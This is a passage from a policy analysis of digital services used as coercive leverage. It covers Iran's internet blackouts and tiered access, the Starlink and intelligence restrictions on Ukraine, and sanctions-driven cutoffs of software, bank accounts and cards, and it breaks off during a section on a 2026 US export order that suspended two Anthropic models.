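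Unusually, the sender provides this substitute. It reduces the harm the blackout does to both the government and the public, but it also pushes people towards state-approved messaging apps and websites, where they may be easier to watch. A virtual private network (VPN) disguises a user's traffic so that it can get past filters. An activist quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said that anyone who opened a government-approved app while using a VPN could be identified and cut off.

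Iranians choose VPNs for themselves as a substitute. About 82% of Iranian internet users rely on them, according to a trade association report cited in *The price of access*. People used VPNs and similar tools to get past the blackout in June 2025. In the longer blackout of 2026, only a few could afford the advanced versions that still worked (Reuters (2026)).

Satellite terminals bypass the national network by connecting to a company's satellites. After the 2025 war, Iran made it a crime to buy, sell, import or use an unauthorised terminal. Offenders face prison, and possibly execution if a court decides they meant to act against the state. In January 2026 the authorities also jammed the signals. Other governments have begun to restrict satellite service too. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 satellite shutdowns in 2025, up from four the year before, and most involved confiscation, arrests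 or licensing rules. People with working terminals still depend on the company that runs the satellites, as Ukraine's army has found.

Substitutes existed in Iran, but most people could not afford them or feared punishment for using them. A government that cuts off its own people can also punish them for adapting. In Germany in 2022, by contrast, the government helped to find new gas.

A government that blocks the internet at home also harms itself. In September 2026 Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said that filtering undermined the state's security because it drove so many people to VPNs (Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*). Lawmakers have nevertheless received a new draft bill that would tighten censorship and limit access, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*.

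### Access for approved users

Some Iranians stayed online throughout the wartime blackout. In mid-April, six weeks in, officials and approved influencers were still posting freely on social media, according to Modern Ghana's *Inside Iran’s new two-tier internet access, as blackout drags on*. On 14 April the government unveiled a wider scheme, Internet Pro, which sold a less restricted connection to people and firms that qualified. Its stated purpose was to help businesses survive the crisis, and the first groups to receive it included members of chambers of commerce and a computer trade body.

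Applicants had to prove their identity. Their access depended on their profession or institution, the commitments they made and how far the security services trusted them, according to RaazNet's *The New Map of Tiered Internet Access in Iran* (2026). Academics, journalists and traders each got a different level of access. The reformist newspaper *Shargh* complained that the state was turning a civic right into an "allocable privilege".

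Internet Pro was an offer that individuals could accept, and some did. Al Jazeera's *Iran expands limited internet access but restrictions remain for most* described eligible people and businesses "giving in" and signing up. No such scheme had operated on a significant scale in the earlier blackouts. They gave the state their details and paid for a connection that many of them resented having to ask for. The general blackout had not required them to do anything, so selective restoration changed their conduct in a way that the blackout alone had not. But it depended on the blackout, because few people would have paid for Internet Pro if the ordinary connection had worked.

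Others qualified for Internet Pro but refused it. Iran International, a broadcaster run by exiles, published messages from viewers who praised them. Its audience is hostile to the government, so these messages are a poor guide to how common refusal was, and the government has not published the number of subscribers.

Signing up also shows only limited obedience. A trader may register to keep a business going and still despise the government and say so to friends. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) found that networks of approved accounts kept publishing material favourable to the state while most Iranians were offline. But the authorities chose whom to approve, presumably people who already supported them. Comparing what the same traders and academics wrote before and after they subscribed would better test whether access changes what people say.

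The scheme's design makes such pressure possible. Users whose access depends on the security services' trust have a reason to avoid offending them, even if nobody makes an explicit demand. However, the authorities did not rely on this to keep their known critics quiet. After general access returned, they directly threatened and intimidated many activists, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

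## Satellite internet and intelligence withheld from Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces rely on Starlink, a satellite internet network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and on the United States for much of their intelligence. Neither supplier is at war with Ukraine, but both have restricted these digital services, sometimes to get something from Kyiv and sometimes for other reasons.

### What Ukraine stood to lose

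Starlink's small terminals work even where fighting has destroyed the networks on the ground. Soldiers at the front use them to direct drones, gather intelligence and talk to each other, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told Bajak (2023) that 24,000 terminals were operating in the country in December 2022, most of them donated. The number has probably grown since.

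Ukrainian forces also have accounts on Starshield, a military version of Starlink that uses the same satellites. The US Defense Department manages it and Germany pays for Ukraine's access, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026).

American intelligence also protects civilians. A group of US satellites detects the heat of a missile launch, which gives people in Kyiv a few minutes to reach a shelter. Marc DeVore of the think tank Chatham House said in The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026) that Europe has nothing equivalent.

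### Coverage that SpaceX refused

In late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops were trying to retake the Kherson region, Musk told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage there, according to three people cited in Insurance Journal (2025). Drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian positions at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson. SpaceX called the story inaccurate, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*.

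Ukrainian officials had earlier given Bajak a more innocent explanation for the outages. They said SpaceX had blocked service in Russian-held areas to keep Russia from using it, and Ukrainian troops had advanced into those areas faster than expected. The block could explain some of the outages and a new order could explain others.

The same autumn, Musk refused to provide Starlink coverage for a surprise attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea. The refusal came to light in Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, and Pringle (2023) reported the furious reaction in Kyiv. Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched the service off, then corrected this to say that it had never been on near Crimea and that Musk had declined to extend it. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

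SpaceX attached no demands to these limits, so it was vetoing particular operations rather than coercing Ukraine. Chavez notes that the company needed no order from Washington to do this.

### Starlink in the minerals talks

By February 2025 the Trump administration wanted a share of Ukraine's mineral wealth in return for American support. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent brought a draft agreement to Kyiv on 12 February, and President Volodymyr Zelensky refused to sign it. Three sources then told Reuters that US negotiators had raised the possibility of disconnecting Starlink (Diakonov, 2025, *US threatens to cut Ukraine off from Starlink*). One of the sources said Ukraine was told on 20 February that, without a deal, it faced "imminent shutoff" (Ukrinform, *U.S. may cut Ukraine’s access to Starlink over minerals deal*).

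Musk said the report was false, and in March he wrote about switching off Starlink, "We would never do such a thing." All the published versions rely on the same Reuters report, so they don't corroborate each other. Musk's denial also doesn't settle what American negotiators may have said without asking him.

Ukraine had agreed to the terms of a deal by 25 February, according to DW's *Ukraine agrees to terms of US minerals deal, reports say* (2025). If the threat was real, it may have sped up that agreement. But Zelensky had not accepted the first draft, and Ukraine had many other reasons to keep Washington on its side, above all its need for American weapons.

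### Eight days in March 2025

Zelensky was supposed to sign the agreement at the White House on 28 February. Instead, he argued with Trump and Vice-President JD Vance in front of the cameras and left without signing.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Trump halted deliveries of military aid |
| 4 March | Zelensky called the quarrel "regrettable", said he was ready to sign the minerals agreement, and proposed a truce in the air and at sea if Russia did the same |
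| 5 March | US officials confirmed that they had also paused intelligence sharing |
| 7 March | The satellite company Maxar said Washington had suspended Ukrainian access to a government programme that supplies its images |
| 8 March | Russian soldiers crawled through a disused gas pipeline to attack near Sudzha, the main town that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region |
| 11 March | American and Ukrainian officials met at Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, and Washington agreed to restore intelligence and aid at once |
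| 12 March | Poland said that arms were again crossing its territory into Ukraine |
| 13 March | Russia announced that it had retaken Sudzha |

Accounts differed on how complete the intelligence pause was. Starlink stayed on throughout.

The most obvious place to look for battlefield damage is Sudzha, where Ukrainian troops lost American intelligence just as Russia attacked. The loss can only have made their position worse, but that position had been deteriorating for weeks, and Russian drones were already hitting their main supply road. Nobody can separate the effect of a few days without intelligence from the effects of those problems. The halt in weapons deliveries probably mattered even less at the front, because Ukraine could draw on stocks that had already arrived.

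At Jeddah, Ukraine said it was ready to accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire if Russia also accepted it and observed it at the same time. This went further than the truce in the air and at sea that Zelensky had proposed a week earlier. Ukraine and the United States also agreed to conclude the minerals deal as soon as possible.

The pause probably pushed Ukraine from a partial truce to a full one, and it certainly made it urgent for Ukraine to respond. But Ukraine had accepted a minerals deal before the pause, so the pause cannot explain that decision. Kyiv also needed American weapons and a say in Washington's talks with Moscow, so it would have tried to repair relations after the quarrel even if the intelligence had kept flowing.

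Ukraine also gave up little by meeting the demand. It did not have to stop fighting unless Russia did, and Vladimir Putin answered two days later with conditions. By agreeing first, Ukraine left Russia to explain why the war was continuing. The joint statement contained both the concession and the promise of relief, so Ukraine could be fairly sure of getting its intelligence back. Truman's message to de Gaulle in 1945 had worked in similar circumstances. Neither case suggests that a cutoff would have made the target surrender something it considered vital.

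Fear of further demands proved justified. Later in March, the Trump administration sought wider access to Ukraine's minerals and energy assets, according to two Ukrainian officials cited in *US seeks to reopen terms of Ukraine minerals deal, FT reports* (Abraham, 2025). But Ukraine was still able to bargain, despite depending so heavily on the United States, and the agreement that the two governments signed on 30 April was much milder than the early drafts. It set up a joint investment fund that both would run as equals. Ukraine kept ownership of its resources and promised the fund half of the state's revenue from new licences to extract them. Trump had wanted Ukraine to repay past aid, but the agreement did not require this. It also gave Ukraine no explicit security guarantee.

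### Shutting out the Russian terminals

SpaceX had never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals imported through other countries and registered in the names of front men. By the end of 2025 they were attaching the terminals to drones that could hit targets 80 kilometres behind the lines. SpaceX couldn't simply switch off service in the area, because Ukrainian units there were using the same network.

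The Insider describes the solution's two stages. By 31 January 2026, terminals in Ukraine were losing their signal when they moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour, which disabled them on fast drones. On 2 February, Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced the second stage, a whitelist of terminals. Soldiers registered theirs through the army's battlefield management system, and civilians and companies used public service centres or a government website. SpaceX disconnected unregistered terminals.

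Russian troops were reporting mass disruption by 5 February. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said Russian units had "lost all control" and had stopped attacking in many places, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*. He had an interest in saying so, but the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also judged that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply lines.

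The block shows that a provider can deny service to one user and keep it running for another a few hundred metres away. Nobody had to identify every Russian terminal, because all other users had to prove that they were entitled to the service. Ukrainian units that had not registered in time also lost their connections. Like SpaceX's earlier limits, the block was not tied to any demand.

The block also gave Ukraine a new weakness. Kirill Lyukov of the Serhiy Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, told Militarnyi that terminals still lost their connection above roughly 70 kilometres an hour. Ukrainian drones could stay connected at higher speeds only because their special military accounts were exempt. Whoever controlled the exemption could ground many of those drones by withdrawing it.

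### The refinery dispute

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their connections in this way. The United States wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries because Trump blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the November elections. American officials threatened to withhold intelligence, including warnings of Russian missile launches. According to sources' accounts relayed by Meduza (2026), they also threatened to end the arrangement under which European countries buy American weapons for Ukraine.

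At first the pressure seemed to work. Trump announced an energy ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine on 11 October, and Ukraine stopped hitting refineries. But Russia continued to attack Ukraine's power grid, and by 14 October 600,000 people had no electricity. Ukraine's partners also gave it no warning of ballistic missile attacks on Kyiv on two successive nights. On the night of 14 October, Starshield terminals on fast-moving drones began to fail.

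The next day, the governor of Russia's Ryazan region reported a refinery fire after a Ukrainian attack. Zelensky told the Financial Times, "The block (on attacking refineries) is out. We're done," according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine resumes strikes on Russian refineries as Zelensky says ‘we’re done’* (2026).

Two American officials and a Western one said the order to slow Starshield came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official replied that "no such request was ever made by the president", which does not rule out a request by someone else. Musk said only the military and the president decide such limits. Lyukov thought a software fault was possible, and Kyiv first heard that the problem was technical. But a senior Ukrainian official said Washington later told Kyiv that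 the slowdown was a White House decision, so it was probably deliberate. The reason the missile warnings failed is less clear, since Trump said the United States was still sharing intelligence.

The slowdown was badly timed if Washington meant to keep Ukraine from attacking refineries. Ukraine had already stopped its attacks when its service got worse, so it had little reason to think that further restraint would be rewarded. Russia's attacks on the grid gave Ukraine another reason to resume, and it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered. Zelensky now said that the "minimum" he would accept for stopping again was more American Patriot interceptors, which shoot down missiles.

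The slowdown also did not prevent the refinery strikes, because Starlink does not work over Russian territory and the drones that hit refineries didn't use it. It hurt other operations, including attacks on Russian supplies in occupied territory and interceptor drones used against Russia's Shahed attack drones. By 15 October terminals were working at up to 160 kilometres an hour, so some service returned just as Ukraine resumed attacking refineries.

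Just Security describes Musk's power over Starlink as a preview of the leverage private AI companies might have. This comparison fits Kherson and Crimea better than the refinery dispute, in which a government apparently used a private company's network for its own purposes.

The speed limits returned in November. Zelensky said they applied along the front line and over occupied territory and made it "impossible" to use interceptors against Shaheds (Heins, *Ukraine seeks explanation on Starshield speed restrictions from US*, 2026). SpaceX said it had imposed no restrictions and blamed technical problems (Militarnyi, *SpaceX Cited Technical Reasons for Starshield Restrictions on Ukraine*, 2026). If the limits were deliberate, denying them made it hard to demand anything in return for lifting them, as with the internet shutdowns that governments would not acknowledge.

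### Why the substitutes were partial

The most obvious replacement for Starlink is OneWeb, a network owned by the French company Eutelsat. In March 2025, Eutelsat said it could match Starlink's coverage and response times in Europe. But OneWeb had about 600 satellites and Starlink some 7,000, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). OneWeb's terminals are also more expensive, and they are hard to fit on a drone because they are heavier and bulkier and use more power. Ukraine would have to replace thousands of terminals, because Starlink's equipment works only with Starlink. The EU's planned network, IRIS², is years from operation.

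Some Ukrainian units had prepared. In October, a drone battalion told Militarnyi that everyone had known "sooner or later this day would come" and that it had systems that did not need Starlink. Russia claims that Ukraine is using another company's satellite terminal for long-range strikes. *This is not Starlink* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Beskrestnov would neither confirm nor deny this. That terminal weighs six kilograms, while the smallest Starlink model weighs just over one.

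Intelligence is even harder to replace. France said during the March 2025 pause that it was sharing its own intelligence, and European governments can supply satellite images and intercepted messages, but they can't supply the launch warnings. Ukraine can't stockpile warnings the way Germany stockpiled gas, because a warning is useful only for the few minutes before a missile lands.

Ukraine is therefore looking for alternatives while trying to keep what it has. According to Militarnyi's *Starshield Contract Expires in 2027* (2026), its Starshield agreement expires in mid-2027, or in April by another account, and Ukraine was seeking an extension in November. Earlier in 2026, it asked Washington for permission to use Starlink over Russia as well, and for more than $1 billion to pay for it, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory,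 Zelenskyy Says*. By December, its NATO allies also wanted their own satellite systems, although they had not lost any service, Tucker and Lawrence (2026) reported in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*.

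## Software, bank accounts and payment cards withdrawn from people, firms and a country

Embargoes and blackouts mostly hurt people who cannot meet the demand. A cutoff aimed at one person or firm might avoid that problem, because the target may be able to do what the sender wants. But senders often cut off services such as email accounts or credit cards without offering any way to get them back. Canada and China did offer a way, and some people seem to have complied, although both governments also had police and courts to enforce their demands.

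### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague prosecutes individuals for war crimes and genocide. The United States is not a member. In November 2024 the court's judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The Trump administration responded in February 2025 with sanctions on the prosecutor, Karim Khan, which made it illegal for American companies to provide services to him. *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) cites court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Banks in Britain, his home country, had blocked his accounts.

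Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disputed this, telling journalists that the company had never stopped serving the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft then told the British Parliament that the court itself had decided to disconnect Khan. Chavez recounts that Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely. The company still maintains that the court decides which users have access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

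If the reports are right, this was successful coercion of the court's administrators. Microsoft asked for something small that they could do in minutes and it could easily check, and the whole court stood to lose its email if they refused. Washington did not need to threaten to cut off the court's software, because Microsoft had its own reasons to avoid breaking American law.

The sanctioned judges had no such easy way to get the sanctions lifted. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian who has been under American sanctions since August 2025, described their effects to Amos (2026) in *There Are No Bricks Here*. Banks in the Netherlands and Canada cancelled all her credit cards, though neither country had sanctioned her. She can't call an Uber or book a hotel, and shopping online is nearly impossible. Washington objects to her joining a 2020 ruling that let the prosecutor investigate events in Afghanistan,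 which could in theory include the conduct of Americans. The court has given that investigation low priority since 2021, four years before Prost was sanctioned. She cannot take back the ruling, and her term ends in March 2027.

The sanctions have not made the court visibly retreat on the Israeli case. In July 2025 the judges refused Israel's request to withdraw the warrant. In August 2026 Washington added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer to its sanctions list, and the court called this a "flagrant attack" on its independence, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). Washington would probably not have kept adding names if it had got what it wanted. Prosecutors may still have avoided new cases that would anger the Americans, and outsiders could not easily detect that.

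On 9 October 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced sanctions on the International Criminal Court as a whole that would ban transactions with it (AFP's *US announces sanctions on ICC, hours after Nobel award to former judge* (2026)). They are due to take effect on 7 April 2027. At the end of November the court's 125 member states were meeting to discuss how to delay or soften them (van den Berg's *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026)). Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) calls the delay before they take effect a six-month ultimatum.

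An ultimatum needs a demand that the target can meet in time. In December 2025 an American official named three demands: drop the investigations of Israeli leaders, formally close the one in Afghanistan, and amend the court's founding treaty to bar the court from prosecuting Trump or his officials. Prosecutors and judges might manage the first two. But most amendments to the treaty need ratification by seven-eighths of the members, or 110 countries, and take effect a year after that. Rubio has also said he wants to tear the court down "brick by brick", which gives its members little reason to think concessions would save it.

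In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. This should protect the court's documents and email, but it won't help Prost get a credit card, because a payment card is useful only if banks and shops elsewhere accept it.

### An oil refiner and a private bank

In July 2025 Microsoft cut off the Indian company Nayara Energy's office software, including its email, because of sanctions that the European Union, but not India, had imposed on the company on 18 July. Nayara, which the Russian oil company Rosneft partly owns, has about 8% of India's refining capacity and about 7% of its filling stations. According to S&P Global, Nayara complained that it could no longer reach its own data and that Microsoft was relying on a "unilateral interpretation" of European law.

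Nayara took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court, which on 28 July ordered the company to respond. Microsoft restored all services two days later, before the hearing, Rediff (2025) reported. Nayara then withdrew its petition, according to Thyagarajan in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. No judge therefore decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to act, although Nayara announced that the court had closed the case in its favour.

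Microsoft had not asked Nayara for anything, and Nayara could not have removed its Russian shareholder or the European sanctions in a week. It got its software back by putting pressure on Microsoft, which has a subsidiary and many customers in India, so an Indian court could have made the cutoff expensive. Microsoft did not say why it restored the service, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered. The refinery kept running without email. Nayara reduced its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

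A Swiss bank gave up much faster. MBaer Merchant Bank in Zurich had just over 60 employees and held 4.9 billion francs for its clients at the end of 2025. Early in February 2026 the Swiss regulator, FINMA, withdrew the bank's licence because the bank had helped clients get round official freezes on their assets. According to FINMA (2026), 98% of the assets the bank had most recently taken in came from high-risk clients. MBaer appealed, and a court barred FINMA from enforcing or announcing its decision until the appeal was over.

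On 26 February the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding correspondent accounts for MBaer. Foreign banks use these accounts to make and receive payments in dollars. The next day MBaer withdrew its appeal and went into liquidation. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes this as a response to the American threat. FINMA gave no reason in its announcement, but MBaer had resisted for three weeks, and the timing is hard to explain otherwise. The Treasury never finalised the rule.

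This shows how much a bank fears losing dollar payments, but it is poor evidence for coercion, because the Treasury had not offered to drop its proposal if MBaer withdrew the appeal. A licence would have been worth very little to MBaer without access to dollars, so the proposal removed the bank's reason to keep fighting for one. A healthy bank with honest clients would have had more to save, and might have offered to change its conduct instead.

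### Canada's frozen accounts

In early 2022 protesters against pandemic rules parked hundreds of vehicles in central Ottawa and blocked several border crossings. The federal government declared an emergency on 14 February. An order that took effect the next day required banks and other financial companies to stop serving anyone who took part in the banned protests. Isabelle Jacques, a finance official, explained in testimony on openparliament.ca that the order also required them to resume service when the person stopped taking part. The deputy finance minister, Michael Sabia, said "all that had to happen was for those people to leave", according to CP24's *Deputy finance minister says protests came at delicate time for Canada's economy*.

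This was a proper coercive demand because each protester could meet it alone on the same day, giving up little beyond the protest, and the order provided for relief.

Few people lost their accounts, though the counts differ. The table uses figures from a review by the Parliament of Canada.

| Who reported | What they counted | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Finance | Accounts, credit cards and credit lines | About 280 | C$8 million |
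| Federal police | Accounts, credit cards and credit lines | 257 | Not given |
| Canadian Bankers Association | Accounts at banks | About 180 | C$8.3 million |
| Canadian Credit Union Association | Accounts at credit unions | Fewer than 10 | Under C$0.5 million |

The number of frozen accounts is a poor measure of whether the threat worked, because protesters who went home in time did not have theirs frozen. Ministers, police chiefs and officials told Parliament's review that the measures were a significant deterrent and made protesters leave. These witnesses were not neutral, because they had proposed the measures or carried them out.

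The timing makes their claim difficult to test. Police began clearing Ottawa on 18 February, three days after the order took effect, and had largely finished by the 20th. Banks began unfreezing accounts on the 21st and had released all those frozen under the order by the 24th. A protester who drove away on the 17th may have feared missing a mortgage payment, being arrested, or both. Steve Bell, who led Ottawa's police during the operation, said the power to close off the city centre was the most important one the emergency gave him. The freezes probably reduced the crowd somewhat, but the police operation cleared the streets.

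The government also wanted to cut off the protests' funding, which Jacques called its main aim. The finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, said the order had "worked", meaning that it had kept the financial system from funding the blockades (Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Finance* (2022)). Cutting off the money would have weakened the protests even if nobody obeyed. An earlier attempt by a private company had achieved less. The fundraising site GoFundMe removed the protesters' campaign on 4 February, after it had raised just over $10 million, but supporters gave about $13 million through a rival site, GiveSendGo.

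Paul Rouleau, the judge who led a public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that freezing the accounts had been appropriate. But in January 2024 the Federal Court held that the government had used its emergency powers unreasonably and breached Canadians' rights (Torys, *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government’s powers*, 2024). The appeal court agreed in January 2026. It found that the order's execution had been "ad hoc and fraught with confusion", and that making banks disclose their customers' property without a warrant was an unreasonable search (Federal Court of Appeal, *2026 FCA 6*, 2026). The Supreme Court agreed that October to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*, 2026). The first ruling came almost two years after the Canadians had regained access to their accounts, whereas Nayara was back online two days after a court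 took up its case.

### China's list of judgment defaulters

China uses a similar method to collect debts, on a far larger scale. Since 2013 its Supreme People's Court has published a list of people and companies that have ignored a court judgment that, in the courts' view, they could obey. A listed person cannot buy a plane ticket or a seat on a high-speed train. The ban is easy to enforce because buyers must give an identity number, which the booking system can check against the list. Debtors can get off the list by paying what they owe or settling with the creditor.

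The main evidence on whether defaulters pay comes from the authorities. They reported that by the end of 2018 the restrictions had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets and 5.5 million to buy high-speed rail tickets, and that about 3.5 million defaulters had met their obligations under this pressure. The list had more than 12 million entries by then, so a little over a quarter had complied.

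The list may not be the only reason so many people paid. Chinese courts can also seize a debtor's savings or detain the debtor, and some people would have paid late anyway. The official total does not separate these causes. A better test would compare debtors whom the courts listed immediately with similar debtors whom they listed a year later.

The remaining defaulters have reasons to hold out. They can still buy tickets for slow trains and long-distance buses, and the travel ban is the same whether someone owes a month's wages or the debts of a failed property company. The ban should therefore be much better at collecting small debts than large ones, just as sanctions win small concessions more often than large ones.

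### Why Russians could still pay by card

Visa and Mastercard withdrew from all of Russia without demanding anything of individual Russians. On 5 March 2022, nine days after the invasion of Ukraine began, both companies said they would suspend operations there. Within a week, cards from Russian banks had stopped working abroad and on foreign websites, and foreign cards had stopped working in Russia. But inside the country, Russians kept paying for groceries with their existing Visa and Mastercard cards.

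Russians could still use their Visa and Mastercard cards at home after the two companies left in 2022 because Russia had responded to a much smaller cutoff by building its own payment system. In March 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, the two companies stopped serving the customers of several Russian banks. Russia then set up a national payment system under its central bank and required all domestic card payments to pass through it from 2015. When someone pays in a Moscow shop, the shop's bank sends the request to this system, which passes it to the customer's bank and settles the payment between the two, so no message has to leave the country. Russia also launched its own card, Mir. After Visa and Mastercard left, Russian banks let customers use their old cards beyond the printed expiry date.

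Russians therefore depended on the two American brands much less than it had seemed. The withdrawal did hurt Russians abroad, including some who had left because they opposed the war. Mir was a weak substitute there, and several Turkish banks stopped accepting it in September 2022 after the US government warned that they might face sanctions. The withdrawal applied to everyone with an account at a Russian bank, so even a Russian who publicly condemned the invasion could not get a working card in return.

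### What it takes to press people one at a time

A sender that wants to treat people differently must first identify them. Canada's police sometimes gave banks little more than a licence plate number. Banks froze four or five accounts that were not on the police list, and bank representatives complained of poor guidance. Rouleau thought it unjust that people could lose access to their money because a spouse was at the protest, according to The Post Millennial's *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, report concludes*. China avoids much of this confusion because its ticket sellers already ask for an identity number. Iran made applicants for its better internet connection prove their identity.

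The sender must also be able to tell when someone has complied. Canada's banks couldn't see whether a customer was still in a truck outside Parliament, so they waited for the police to tell them whose accounts to unfreeze. One customer convinced the bank directly that they had left Ottawa. A Chinese court has an easier task, because it can confirm with the creditor that a debt has been paid.

Targeting a particular person gains the sender nothing over a general embargo unless that person can meet the demand alone. A protester can go home and a debtor with savings can pay, but Prost cannot reverse a ruling alone, and no filling-station manager at Nayara could change who owned the company.

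Finally, people need to believe they will get the service back if they comply. Canada's order promised this in writing, but Rouleau found that the government should have given people a clearer way to get their accounts unfrozen. A vague promise lowers p in the earlier inequality, so people have less reason to give in. Microsoft could make a more convincing promise to the ICC's administrators, because they still had their email and would keep it if they disconnected Khan.

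Even where all this is in place, it is hard to show that the cutoff itself made people comply. Canada had riot police and China has courts that can lock up debtors, while a private company would have to rely on the loss of its service alone. Canada's police also had to track only a few hundred people for nine days. To track millions, a sender would have to choose demands that a computer can check, such as a payment or a signed contract.

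## The order that removed two AI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had switched both off for everyone, and Fable stayed off for nearly three weeks. The order showed that Washington can take a leading AI model away from its allies overnight. But Washington demanded nothing from the people abroad who lost access, so the episode is not an example of successful coercion.

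### How one letter reached everyone

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern. The directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

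Anthropic had no quick way to apply the order only to foreigners, so it cut off Americans too. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that people open an account with an email address and a form that doesn't ask their nationality. A VPN can disguise their location, and a foreign engineer in a San Francisco office connects from the same place as American colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
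|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sent its letter, and Anthropic disabled both models |
| 15–17 June | Leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met at Evian in France |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued the government |
| 26 June | Commerce let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models |
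| 1 July | Fable became available again worldwide |

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to consider checking the nationality of people who use AI through their systems. If AI companies adopt such checks, Washington could use a later order to cut off one country without affecting American users. SpaceX gained a similar ability in Ukraine when it made users register their terminals.

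### Whether using a model abroad is an export

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular transaction, which takes effect at once and without public consultation. Commerce had previously used these letters mainly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs the controls, told Congress in July that the letters don't need formal approval from other departments, S&P Global reported.

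The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off civilians in countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

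It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the provider's servers, and the user receives only an answer. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic's foreign engineers might receive the technology in this sense if they work directly with the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary users do not receive it, because they never see the weights, the design or the source code.

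Commerce's past positions support that view. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if Commerce already had that power.

The government could reply that a model's answers can leak the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to the laborious work of reconstructing source code from compiled software. The deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, so the possibility of copying a model seems a weak reason to treat every use as an export.

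In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers a narrower theory that gives the government a better case. If a model's answer contains information needed to build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, the answer might be an export. This could justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking everything else, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from the rest.

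Legion asked a court to strike down the order but dropped its suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge decided whether the order was lawful, so the federal government can try the same method again. Even if it eventually lost in court, it might by then have kept a model offline for weeks.

### Why Washington acted

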